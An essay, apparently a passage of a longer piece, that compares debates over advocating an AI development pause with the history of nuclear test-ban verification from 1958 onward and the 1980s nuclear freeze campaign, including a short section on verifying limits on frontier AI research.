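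Soares admits that he and his friend each read the failure as confirming what they already thought. In the LessWrong replies to *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, one critic asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely would not have. Soares answered that, as he remembered it, he had expected his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public debate, though he warned that this could be hindsight. So the two were judging the bill by different standards. The critic has the better argument if the aim is to pass a law this year, but Soares's advice makes more sense if the aim is to prepare people for a much stronger law later, as Overton recommended.

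Another person thought a stronger bill was politically impossible, but would have preferred no bill to what happened. Someone else pointed out that sensible politicians judge a bill by its effects, whatever its supporters say it is for. An explicit warning about extinction would not have stopped Cruz from asking what the bill would do to American companies.

Soares's best evidence that frankness works is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their idea of where the Overton window was. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and nobody sent a milder book to a similar group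 for comparison. The friend also cautioned that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

The critic thought the window had moved almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff had already been receptive in the summer of 2023, and that the dinner took place in late 2024, before the Chinese company DeepSeek's new model alarmed Washington. But ChatGPT had been out for more than six months by the summer of 2023, so his reply doesn't settle whether people were receptive because he spoke plainly or because they had tried ChatGPT.

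Some advocates who would like a pause think that saying so weakens their political influence. Opponents can quote them as wanting to destroy America's main technological advantage, even when they are asking only for basic reporting rules. The risk is real, but modest demands protect them only partly, as the campaign against SB 1047 showed. One group could campaign for a pause and another for reporting rules, which might protect the second group unless opponents persuade the public that the two are the same. Simpson and colleagues expect that seeing the groups as the same would weaken any benefit to moderates and might even reverse it.

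In a footnote to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares suggests telling a senator plainly what one believes, saying that the senator need not agree, and offering to work together where interests overlap. He does not ask everyone to demand a ban, and he would consider it courageous for someone at an AI company to say that all such companies, including their own, should ideally shut down.

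One participant still had an honest reason to avoid saying that the race "should stop". He put the chance of disaster at about 25% and thought many campaigns to stop AI would make things worse, so he wanted to specify which kind he supported. He compared the slogan to Iranian leftists' demand for an end to the Shah's rule, which didn't specify what should replace it. Another participant answered that many safety researchers obviously wish AI development would stop but tell outsiders only that stopping is a naive strategy. The first agreed that he had sometimes made this mistake and said he was trying to mention the wish more consistently.

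## Doubts about verification in the nuclear test-ban debates

Between 1958 and 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators tried to ban all nuclear tests, and the leaders of all three countries apparently wanted them to succeed. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and underwater, but not underground, partly because many American scientists doubted that anyone could reliably detect underground tests. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 of them. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the early talks on a comprehensive test-ban treaty (CTBT), concludes that detection was far easier than the negotiators believed. By the late 1960s, seismologists already had the monitoring capability the United States had asked for in 1963. The test ban therefore strongly supports the charge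 that expert doubt blocks agreements, although the experts were not the only obstacle.

### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Underground explosions and earthquakes both send waves through the Earth. The early negotiators relied almost exclusively on the fastest, the P-wave, which travels through rock much as sound travels through air. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, pushing towards some stations and pulling away from others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. A clear downward first movement at even one station would therefore rule out an explosion.

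This "first motion" test works only if the first movement stands out from the constant trembling of the ground. The waves from a small explosion may be so weak at distant stations that nobody can tell which way the ground moved first. A country could also cheat by switching a few wires in its seismographs to make an upward movement look like a downward one. Western experts therefore refused to rely on stations run by the country being monitored.

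Small explosions are also harder to pick out because small earthquakes are so common. Seismologists describe size by magnitude, and each added unit means a wave ten times as large. In 1962, American researchers estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 and about 170 above magnitude 4.0. They thought an explosion of 19 or 20 kilotons would register at 4.75 and one of 2 kilotons at 4.0 (the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons). Extending a ban from the larger explosions to the smaller ones would therefore have meant sorting through about four times as many earthquakes, most of them with weaker signals. Any event that seismologists could not identify might be a secret test, and someone would have to visit the site to check.

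### The Geneva experts and the new data

President Eisenhower wanted scientists to work out how to monitor a ban before diplomats negotiated one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, replied that a test ban was a political matter and that technical talks were a way of stalling, but he eventually agreed to them. Experts from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958.

Scientists at first had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in 1957, and people were already arguing about how far away it had been detected. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which opposed a ban, had announced that stations detected Rainier no more than 250 miles away. After scientists protested, it changed the figure to about 2,300 miles, because a station in Alaska had recorded the explosion. But the Alaskan record for that day contained many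 other signals of similar size, so it was hard to tell which one came from Rainier.

The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts and thought existing earthquake stations would be enough for underground tests. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships. He thought this network could identify 90% of the earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. The remaining 10% would need inspection, and estimates of their number ranged from the Soviet figure of 20 a year to the American figure of 100.

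The experts recommended a network based on Penney's and agreed that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible. They disagreed about who would decide which suspicious events to inspect. The Western delegates wanted to inspect all of them, while the Soviets wanted a commission to consider each case, with a veto for every member.

The three governments agreed to start treaty negotiations on 31 October and to suspend testing, but first they rushed through more tests. The American series, Hardtack II, included several underground explosions. In January 1959 the chief American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that the results were discouraging. There seemed to be perhaps ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes equivalent to an explosion of a given size as the experts had thought. The Geneva network would reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons, instead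 of 5.

Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, then told Congress that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s, it was clear that the true number was about zero.

The Soviets refused for months to discuss the Hardtack data. Scientists from both sides met to examine them in late 1959. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, by the historian Kai-Henrik Barth, uses the transcripts to show that the scientists split along national lines. They argued about whether the American seismographs were good enough, which readings to count and even how to define magnitude. The Soviets wanted to discard readings taken between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from an explosion, where a layer deep in the Earth weakens the waves. Discarding them raised the average magnitude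 of each explosion and made detection look easier. The Americans insisted on keeping all the readings, which made detection look harder.

Both delegations fitted the results to a formula in which Y is the explosion's size in kilotons and the logarithm is base 10.

| | American scientists | Soviet scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for magnitude | 3.65 + log Y | 4.2 + ⅔ log Y |
| Magnitude of a 20-kiloton explosion | 4.95 | 5.07 |
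| Magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Earthquakes a year worldwide larger than a 1-kiloton explosion | 25,000 | 3,000 |

The two formulas nearly agree for large explosions but differ by about half a unit for small ones. The Soviets' final estimate therefore left far fewer earthquakes to sort through.

Every scientist's position on the data matched his nationality, but Barth does not accuse either side of lying. He found no sign that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the Americans had no instructions to emphasise disagreement. The American delegation also included people who wanted a ban, such as the physicist Hans Bethe, whose government panel had concluded in 1958 that a ban's risks were small and its political advantages large.

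Later measurements put a one-kiloton explosion at about magnitude 3.9 in Nevada and 4.45 at what became the main Soviet test site. Both formulas were wrong by nearly 0.3 for Nevada. For the Soviet site, the Soviet formula was wrong by 0.25 and the American one by 0.8, so the American formula was much less accurate for the country the Americans most wanted to monitor.

They could hardly have known this in 1959, because the Soviet Union had not yet held an underground nuclear test. But they had a hint in March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported that it shook the ground as much as a five-kiloton explosion would in Nevada. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, said he did not accept the report because the Soviets had given no details to confirm it. The report was probably accurate, but given Soviet secrecy, he had little reason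 to believe it.

### A bomb in a big hole

Latter had also given test-ban supporters their worst problem, a theory of how to hide a nuclear explosion. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong seismic wave. If the bomb goes off in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to spring back, and the wave is much weaker. Latter calculated that this "decoupling" could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton explosion, twenty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, might then go undetected by the Geneva network.

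RAND began its work on decoupling, a way a country might hide nuclear tests, at the suggestion of Edward Teller, a nuclear weapons physicist who wanted testing to continue. Teller had already complained that the government's experts ignored deliberate cheating. He wrote that in a contest between a bootlegger and the police, the bootlegger has a great advantage.

Bethe and Latter presented the theory to the Soviets, who, Bethe later recalled, seemed stunned that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale. The head of the Soviet delegation, Yevgeny Fedorov, pointed out that Latter had written a book with Teller against a test ban, and asked whether Latter had come to help end testing or to prevent that. One of Fedorov's colleagues suggested that a cavity might even make the signal stronger. The Soviets eventually conceded that the theory was valid but said that nobody had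 shown it would work in practice.

The practical objection to decoupling was a good one. An American panel thought a tenfold reduction in the signal was more realistic. Experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 generally supported the theory but found a factor below 300. In 1962, American researchers planned a cavity for a 100-ton nuclear explosion, which they expected to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun building the cavity. A country cheating on a test ban would have to dig a far larger one in secret. Yet in March 1963 Romney told Congress that decoupling could weaken signals by a factor of 200.

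Better seismographs can only partly resolve a doubt like this, because detecting weaker signals does not rule out that someone will eventually dig a hole large enough to hide a test.

Bethe's behaviour is relevant to AI researchers who want a pause but doubt that it would work. He wanted a test ban, yet he helped explain the most damaging argument against one. Keeping quiet would not have helped much, because Latter and Teller already had the theory and opposed the ban. By presenting the theory himself, Bethe at least made it harder for the Soviets to dismiss the physics as propaganda.

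### Money for research and a quota of inspections

In response to the bad news, Eisenhower's science adviser asked a panel chaired by the physicist Lloyd Berkner how to improve detection. In March 1959 the panel recommended putting 100 seismometers at each station instead of 10. It thought unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones could identify 98% of one-kiloton events. It also asked for about $18 million a year for research and equipment, plus $12 million a year for two years for experimental explosions. National funding for American seismology had been only about $0.7 million a year.

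The resulting programme, Project Vela, raised government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold, according to Barth. Some of the money went to a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismic stations, whose earthquake records also helped scientists understand how the Earth's plates move.

Vela's early results were mixed. In December 1961, stations as far away as Japan and Sweden detected Gnome, a three-kiloton explosion in a salt dome in New Mexico. Its signals were stronger than those from a five-kiloton explosion in Nevada, which was encouraging. But seismologists misjudged its location and calculated that it was about 130 kilometres deep, when it was about 350 metres deep. The criteria the Soviets had proposed would have classified Gnome as an earthquake, so inspectors could not have searched the site. The news was better in 1962, when improved records reduced the estimated number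 of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40.

In 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75 and to inspect about 30% of unidentified events, which it expected would require 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union. The Soviets, who thought Western inspectors would use the visits to spy, offered three. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy lowered the US demand to between eight and ten, but Khrushchev would accept only two or three.

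They could not work out the right number of inspections from seismology. By then, Vela's data suggested 10 to 15 unidentified events of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union each year. Suppose there are 15, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. They have a 20% chance of catching it with three visits and a 67% chance with ten. If three of the 15 events are secret tests, the chance of catching at least one is 52% with three visits and 98% with ten.

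Whether a one-in-five chance of exposure would deter the Soviet Union depended on how much it would gain from one test and how much it feared getting caught, and seismologists had no special knowledge of either. Richards and Zavales similarly criticize Bethe's panel, which in 1958 judged the political merits of a ban although it had no diplomats or political scientists.

### The treaty that left out underground tests

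Kennedy also had trouble at home, because two-thirds of the Senate must consent to a treaty. On 31 January 1963, Teller told influential Republicans in Congress that accepting the latest Soviet proposals would amount to an unpoliced moratorium. Richards and Zavales think a comprehensive ban would not have had enough support in Congress even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had agreed on the number of inspections.

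In July, Khrushchev accepted a treaty that left out underground tests. The American negotiators in Moscow made one last attempt at a full ban. Their only seismologist, Frank Press, tried to meet Soviet seismologists but was told they were all out of town or unavailable. The three governments had a treaty ten days after the talks began.

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty included no verification measures, because each country would rely on its own instruments to detect tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, supported it only if the United States kept up an extensive programme of underground tests. The physicist Edward Teller told senators that by approving the treaty they would "have given away the future safety of this country". The Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

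So Teller could not stop a treaty just by opposing it. This treaty restricted the weapons laboratories much less than a full ban would have. It also reduced the radioactive fallout from atmospheric tests, which had first made people demand a ban. With less fallout, there was less public pressure to stop underground tests.

American seismologists were not responsible for the Soviet government's refusal to accept more than three inspections, or for its decision to break the testing moratorium in 1961. It broke the moratorium with its largest test series ever, which it had obviously been preparing for some time. This gave senators reason to fear secret preparations even without the theory that tests could be hidden in underground cavities.

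Just as the negotiators were giving up, seismologists were finding a better way to identify explosions. Besides P-waves, earthquakes and explosions produce surface waves, which travel along the ground. In 1963 James Brune and his colleagues compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. Most of the earthquakes had surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from explosions whose other waves were the same size. Seismologists could therefore compare surface waves with P-waves instead of guessing which way the ground had moved first.

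A later study by Lynn Sykes and others found that 90% of events of magnitude 4.5 or more could only be earthquakes, because they were more than 30 kilometres deep or more than 25 kilometres offshore. Comparing seismic waves identified the other 10%. With some extra stations in Europe and Asia, these methods would apparently have been enough to monitor the magnitude 4.75 limit that the United States had proposed in 1960.

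By contrast, the first-motion method that the Geneva experts recommended turned out to be very unreliable. The American doubters had been right to distrust it, but wrong to think that a ban would remain so hard to monitor.

### Accusations of cheating under the 1974 treaty

In 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. In Moscow, Nixon had proposed 100 kilotons, but his secretary of state raised the figure after hearing overnight that the secretary of defense insisted on at least 150. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) report in *The Politics of Verification* that stations abroad could readily have monitored either limit. They think the government chose the higher one because it interfered less with American weapons development.

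Everyone could detect explosions that large, so the disagreement was now over how to measure their size. The hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs seismic waves, while the rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets more of their energy through, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan. American scientists had known since the mid-1960s that such differences mattered. In 1965 they exploded an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska, and the formula based on Nevada gave a size of 300 kilotons.

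Richards and Zavales quote formulas, published by seismologists in 1981 and 1992, that give a rough idea of the error. A 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan would have a magnitude of about 6.1. Someone who used the Nevada formula would calculate a yield of about 470 kilotons and conclude that the Soviets had broken the treaty. The US government's own formula was secret, so its figures may have differed.

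In 1977 an Air Force review panel agreed that estimates of Soviet test yields should be corrected downward. To avoid underestimating the yields, it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, which would still make a 150-kiloton test appear to be about 265 kilotons. Throughout the 1980s, the U.S. government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, although several reviews found no technical basis for the charge. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but by no more than random error would explain.

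Officials also misdescribed that random error. Seismologists said their estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, which meant 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have been as large as 300. In fact, a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of appearing to be 150 or smaller, and an equal chance of appearing to be more than 600. A country that relied on this uncertainty to conceal a larger test would have been taking a foolish risk.

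President Reagan's administration instead wanted to measure tests with CORRTEX, a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The blast crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the size of the explosion. CORRTEX cannot detect secret tests, because the host country has to say in advance where and when it will hold a test. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post in the Defense Department, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw this as an advantage, because the longer people spent on methods that could not monitor a complete ban, the easier it would be to put one off.

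In 1988, both governments measured the yield of an American nuclear test. CORRTEX, an American on-site method, gave 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit of 150. The Soviets' distant seismographs, which American specialists had dismissed as unreliable, gave 140 kilotons.

By then, scientists had begun to collect the missing data themselves. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. The following year, members of Congress proposed a government network of 12 stations, which the Soviets seemed willing to accept. The White House rejected the proposal, yet complained that seismologists had no hard data from the Soviet Union.

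Christopher Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, so he and van der Vink were not neutral historians. But they quote the officials directly, and Gaffney did not support a ban himself when he described his former colleagues' thinking. The Senate finally approved the 150-kiloton treaty unanimously in 1990. Before then, the nuclear freeze campaign had faced its own dispute over verification.

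### A ban the Senate would not approve

President Clinton signed a comprehensive ban in 1996. Its monitoring system was designed to have 170 seismic stations, as many as a version of the Geneva network planned in 1960. Fifty of the 1996 treaty's stations would send data continuously and could detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America.

In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. It needed 67 votes to pass. Opponents argued that small tests could still escape detection, and that the United States might need to test its ageing warheads to confirm that they still worked. Seismic monitoring could not have resolved the second concern. One reviewer of a book by the seismologist Lynn Sykes attributes the treaty's failure to Republican opposition.

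A 2002 review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that explosions well below a kiloton were detectable across most of the northern continents. It also concluded that a country could not be confident of hiding a decoupled explosion larger than one or two kilotons, whereas Latter had imagined hiding one of 300 kilotons. A second review, in 2012, found that monitoring had improved further, but the treaty remained unratified. According to its announcement (2026), a seminar by Richards at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security would cover what happens when policymakers are hostile to a conclusion that the technical community strongly holds.

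### How much the doubts mattered

The doubts were reasonable in the late 1950s. The experts had very few explosions to study, their main method was poor, and the country they most wanted to watch was secretive. But mistakes made in good faith should not all err in the same direction, and most of Romney's made verification look harder. He overestimated the number of earthquakes, underestimated what the network could detect, and assumed too weak a signal per kiloton. Any one of these errors might have been harmless, but together they turned roughly zero ambiguous events a year into hundreds. An expert who makes a cautious assumption at every step can end up with a very pessimistic forecast without noticing.

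The doubts of the 1980s are much harder to see as mere caution. The agencies that judged whether a treaty was verifiable also opposed further limits on testing. They could demand more certainty and then turn down the monitoring stations that might have provided it, so almost any remaining uncertainty was enough for a veto.

Doubts about verification led to funding for much of the science that eventually resolved them, since the Berkner panel's budget was a direct response to the setbacks of 1959. However, the largest improvements came from monitoring weapons tests that a comprehensive ban would have prevented, and a ban would not have had to wait for those improvements. Richards and Zavales calculate that the network recommended in 1958, if built, could have monitored events down to about magnitude 3, with signals about ten times weaker than those at magnitude 4, the United States' stated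 goal.

The experts probably had more influence on what the 1963 treaty covered than on whether there was a treaty. Their doubts gave both governments a reason to settle for banning only the tests that were easy to detect, and the weapons laboratories had their own reasons to welcome that compromise. Seismology had improved by 1999, but the Senate still rejected a comprehensive ban because many senators had other objections to it. If the experts had been more optimistic in 1959, Kennedy might have asked for fewer inspections, but he would still have needed Khrushchev and 67 senators to agree.

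### Doubts about checking AI research

Similar doubts about an AI pause centre on research into algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concedes that inspecting monitored chips cannot rule out progress in secret data centres. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed avoiding part of the problem by having factories make only chips that can run existing models, not train new ones. They envisage a pause of about ten years, with older chips registered, monitored and eventually phased out. Two of them told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months, which would be very hard to disguise. They also said that the verification tools were still in development and that their plan assumes the United States and China both want to pause. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race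 to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group accept that training a small model on one computer may be impossible to detect. Like the test-ban negotiators, they would have to decide how large a violation they could tolerate missing. But seismologists could detect smaller explosions as their science improved, whereas better algorithms could let a cheat train a dangerous model with fewer chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes how a secret project can catch up with the frontier sooner if countries keep adding computing power during a pause, so that deterring one requires increasingly close monitoring.

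## The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s

Randall Forsberg, a young American, started as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. According to a history of the 1980s published by Macmillan, she learned there that test-ban talks had stalled with one side at seven inspections a year and the other at three, and she wondered why they had not settled on five. In 1980 she published the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which started one of the largest protest movements in American history.

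The United States and the Soviet Union never adopted the freeze the campaign demanded, so it isn't evidence that a movement can win a demand experts consider infeasible. It does bear on whether such a demand can change other policies, though historians still disagree about how much this one did.

### What the Call asked for

Forsberg wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. Each country would keep the weapons it had, and negotiations to reduce them would follow. According to *The Nuclear Freeze*, a National Academies chapter from the mid-1980s, she later specified that neither country could make more uranium or plutonium for weapons, but that both could replace worn-out missiles with new ones of the same type.

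American peace groups were already asking the United States to stop its nuclear buildup on its own. Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* recounts that in December 1979 Forsberg told them most Americans would agree with them if they asked both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop. The proposal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people", she said in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*. Voters could understand it without knowing the differences between missiles, and opponents could not easily call it one-sided disarmament.

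But the freeze proposal's simplicity also let people support it without agreeing on what it meant. Nobody wrote an authoritative, detailed version. In March 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution that asked the United States and the Soviet Union to "decide when and how" to achieve a verifiable freeze, so senators could vote for it without knowing how a freeze would be verified.

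### Ballots, polls and votes in Congress

The campaign grew quickly, mostly through local votes.

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Ballot in three state senate districts in Massachusetts | 59% in favour |
| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | 159 of 180 in favour |
| 12 June 1982 | Rally in Central Park, New York | Between 750,000 and a million people |
| 5 August 1982 | House of Representatives votes on a freeze | Rejected, 204 to 202 |
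| September and November 1982 | Ballots in ten states | Approved in nine |
| 4 May 1983 | House votes on an amended freeze | Approved, 278 to 149 |
| 31 October 1983 | Senate votes on a freeze | Set aside, 58 to 40 |

The Massachusetts districts also voted for Ronald Reagan as president on the same day, according to *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright, 2022). The 1982 ballots took place in ten states, the District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties. Arizona was the only one of the ten states to vote no. The campaign's own count was about 11.6 million votes in favour and 7.9 million against, according to *The SDI* (Santese, 2023).

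Support in opinion polls changed much less than the size of the crowds. In June 1981, when few Americans had heard of the campaign, 72% told Gallup they would favour an agreement with the Soviet Union to build no more nuclear weapons. Five polls on the freeze in 1983 found average support of 72%, with 20% opposed. The questions were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the campaign mostly revealed an existing majority, which politicians could ignore more easily in a poll than in a vote in their own district.

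An April 1982 poll found 74% in favour of a freeze that was both bilateral and verifiable. Someone who thought that nobody could verify a freeze could still say yes to that question, so the polls don't show that the public rejected the experts' doubts about verification.

The House resolution of 1983 was weaker than its large majority suggests. It was not binding, and opponents added so many amendments that both sides claimed victory. One amendment would have ended the freeze if the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on reductions within a set time. Some members voted for the resolution and also for the MX, a new long-range missile that a real freeze would have banned. The campaign lost some of those members when it decided in December 1983 to ask Congress to stop funding such weapons, as long as the Soviet Union stopped too.

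Forsberg and her colleagues had planned to spend several years building local support before they went to Congress. Kennedy and the other sponsors acted sooner, and the campaign had little choice but to follow. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, also supported a freeze and lost heavily to Reagan.

### What the experts objected to

Reagan's officials said that the Soviet Union was ahead and that a freeze would keep it ahead. The Soviets had more and larger land-based missiles, which might be able to destroy American missiles before launch. A freeze would also stop the United States from replacing its missiles with less vulnerable ones. In Europe, critics of the freeze counted about 600 Soviet intermediate-range missiles that could reach America's allies, and no comparable American ones.

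Freeze supporters answered that the United States had more long-range warheads in total, because it had so many on submarines and bombers. Each country could already destroy the other many times over. Both sides described the arsenals accurately, but they disagreed about whether an advantage in one type of missile mattered when the victim could still retaliate from the sea. The Soviets had made the same objection in 1964, when they rejected an American proposal for a partial freeze because it would have kept them behind the United States. The objection is about whether a freeze is desirable, not whether it is feasible.

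Experts divided differently over verification. The administration said that nobody could reliably verify a ban on producing warheads and small missiles. It also did not accept that a test ban was verifiable, although seismologists had largely settled that question. Some analysts who had defended earlier arms treaties shared the administration's concern about production. They worried most about aircraft and cruise missiles that could carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Inspectors might be able to tell the difference, but they would need more access than either government would allow.

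The campaign answered that a total ban is easier to check than a limit. If a treaty allows 100 new missiles a year, inspectors have to count them, but if it allows none, any new missile they find is a violation. A country also needs fuel plants, factories, support equipment and trained crews to deploy a nuclear weapon, so there are many chances to detect a violation.

Supporters also argued that a little cheating would not matter, because each side already had 20,000 to 30,000 warheads. A hypothetical secret factory making 100 warheads a year would need 50 years to enlarge an arsenal of 25,000 by a fifth. This was probably their best argument, but it is much less reassuring for a pause in AI, where one secret project might overtake everyone else.

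Another objection was that a freeze would take away the United States' bargaining power. Reagan wanted large reductions, and his supporters expected the Soviets to refuse once a freeze had stopped the new American weapons that the Soviets feared. Freeze campaigners thought new American weapons would lead the Soviets to build matching ones, which would make reductions harder.

The clearest doubts about whether a freeze was feasible came from supporters of SALT, the arms-limitation talks that Reagan's predecessors had held with the Soviet Union. Some of them liked the aim of a freeze but expected the negotiations to take years. They feared that the campaign would raise false hopes and distract from SALT II, a treaty the two countries had signed in 1979 but the United States had not ratified. Freeze supporters replied that earlier negotiators had worked out many of the necessary provisions.

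Freeze supporters could also point out that the Soviet Union was willing. It proposed a comprehensive freeze at the United Nations in October 1983, and the General Assembly adopted the Soviet resolution that December by 84 votes to 19, with the United States opposed. American officials dismissed the proposal as propaganda, and it may well have been. Even so, pessimism about whether Moscow would agree can hardly explain why there was no freeze, because Moscow had proposed one and Washington rejected it. Distrust of Soviet promises mattered more, as did the belief that a freeze would be a bad deal even if the Soviets kept to it.

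Critics complained that a freeze would hold back American bombers and submarines while the Soviets kept improving the defences against them. To meet this objection, the House extended the freeze in its 1983 resolution to cover those defences. Critics then pointed out that inspectors would have even more to verify.

### The experts who backed it and the four who asked for something else

Several prominent former officials supported the freeze, including Paul Warnke, who had led the SALT II negotiations for President Carter, and William Colby, a former director of the CIA. Other SALT supporters kept their distance. The National Academies chapter also describes people who shared the doubts about the freeze but endorsed it anyway, because they thought it would push Reagan back to the negotiating table. A voter who saw only their endorsement would not have known about their doubts.

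The most famous expert statement of that spring concerned the first use of nuclear weapons rather than the freeze. It was an April 1982 article in Foreign Affairs by McGeorge Bundy, George Kennan, Robert McNamara and Gerard Smith. Bundy had been national security adviser and McNamara secretary of defense under Kennedy and Johnson. Kennan was a former ambassador to Moscow, and Smith had led the first SALT negotiations. The four men wanted the Western allies to study a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. For decades, the allies had threatened to use them first if they could not otherwise stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

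Their proposal did not require anyone to stop building nuclear weapons. The four wrote that large nuclear forces would still be necessary, and that the allies would need more confidence in their conventional forces. They never mentioned the freeze, but they said that some ideas from the new disarmament movement "may lack practicability for the present", such as a nuclear-free zone from Portugal to Poland, which Soviet missiles could still hit from outside. A critic in The New York Review of Books complained that "no-first-use" and "the freeze" had become the movement's two slogans although they "are not similar".

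Kennan was at least sympathetic to the protesters. A month earlier, in *The naivete of nuclear rivalry*, Kennan (1982) called the movement's growing strength the most striking phenomenon of the early 1980s and predicted that governments could not ignore it. He also warned that it would attract extremists.

White House staff treated the article and the protests as parts of the same problem. The Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze/Nuclear Policy (3)* (2021), a folder from a national security official's files, includes a 12-page draft reply to the four. The reply objects that they wanted citizens to consider the question without waiting for governments, and complains of "an undertone of appeal to anarchy". Another draft warns that the movement was winning over bishops and retired generals, and that Congress might force imprudent arms-control proposals on the president. These drafts show that respectable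 critics worried the White House, but the allies did not adopt the policy the four had recommended.

### What changed in Washington

On 17 April 1982, Reagan said in a radio address that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told people who protested against nuclear war that he was with them. Six months earlier, he had alarmed many people by saying that a nuclear war might stay limited to Europe.

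Reagan's staff had the movement in mind. Five days after the address, his national security adviser, William Clark, wrote to colleagues that the address had been "perfectly timed" for the start of Ground Zero week, a national programme of public education about nuclear war. Clark recommended that Reagan go on television to propose a date for talks on long-range weapons, and he wanted to convince worried Americans that the administration had better solutions than the activists. On 9 May, Reagan announced his proposal for the talks, which opened in June.

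Santese concludes that the protests, together with pressure from Congress and the European allies, led Reagan to make his offer before he had finished the military build-up he wanted to negotiate from. The New Leader's *Nuclear Arms Control*, an article written during the dispute, had predicted something similar. Clark's memo refers to proposals for the talks as if staff were already working on them, so the movement probably affected when Reagan negotiated more than whether he would. The first rounds achieved nothing, and a sceptic could reasonably say that the protesters had so far changed only Reagan's speeches and the timing of the talks.

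The Reagan administration took the campaign seriously. Robert McFarlane, who later became national security adviser, organised officials from several agencies to speak against it around the country, and told each to make at least four public appearances within 30 days. Reagan said in November 1982 that "foreign agents" had helped to start the campaign. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it.

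Congress put more lasting pressure on Reagan, because it controlled the money. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983), by two journalists, credited the freeze with Congress's refusal in December 1982 to pay for production of the MX missile. Congress eventually paid for 50 of the 200 missiles that Reagan wanted. A separate campaign was also fighting the MX, so the freeze does not deserve all the credit. But McFarlane later told Wittner that the administration needed political support to get money for weapons, and could get that support only with "an arms control policy worthy of the name".

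Moderate senators also proposed an alternative, the build-down, which would have required each country to retire two old warheads for every new one it deployed. It gave senators who had voted against the freeze another way to support arms control, and Reagan's negotiators added a version of it to their position in 1983. The build-down is probably the clearest case of the freeze helping a milder proposal. One would not have expected this from the experiments on radical and moderate groups described earlier, but their subjects were members of the public, not senators.

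The SALT supporters who feared the freeze campaign would be a distraction were only partly right. The Senate never approved SALT II, but Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty in 1980, promised in May 1982 not to undercut it if the Soviets showed the same restraint.

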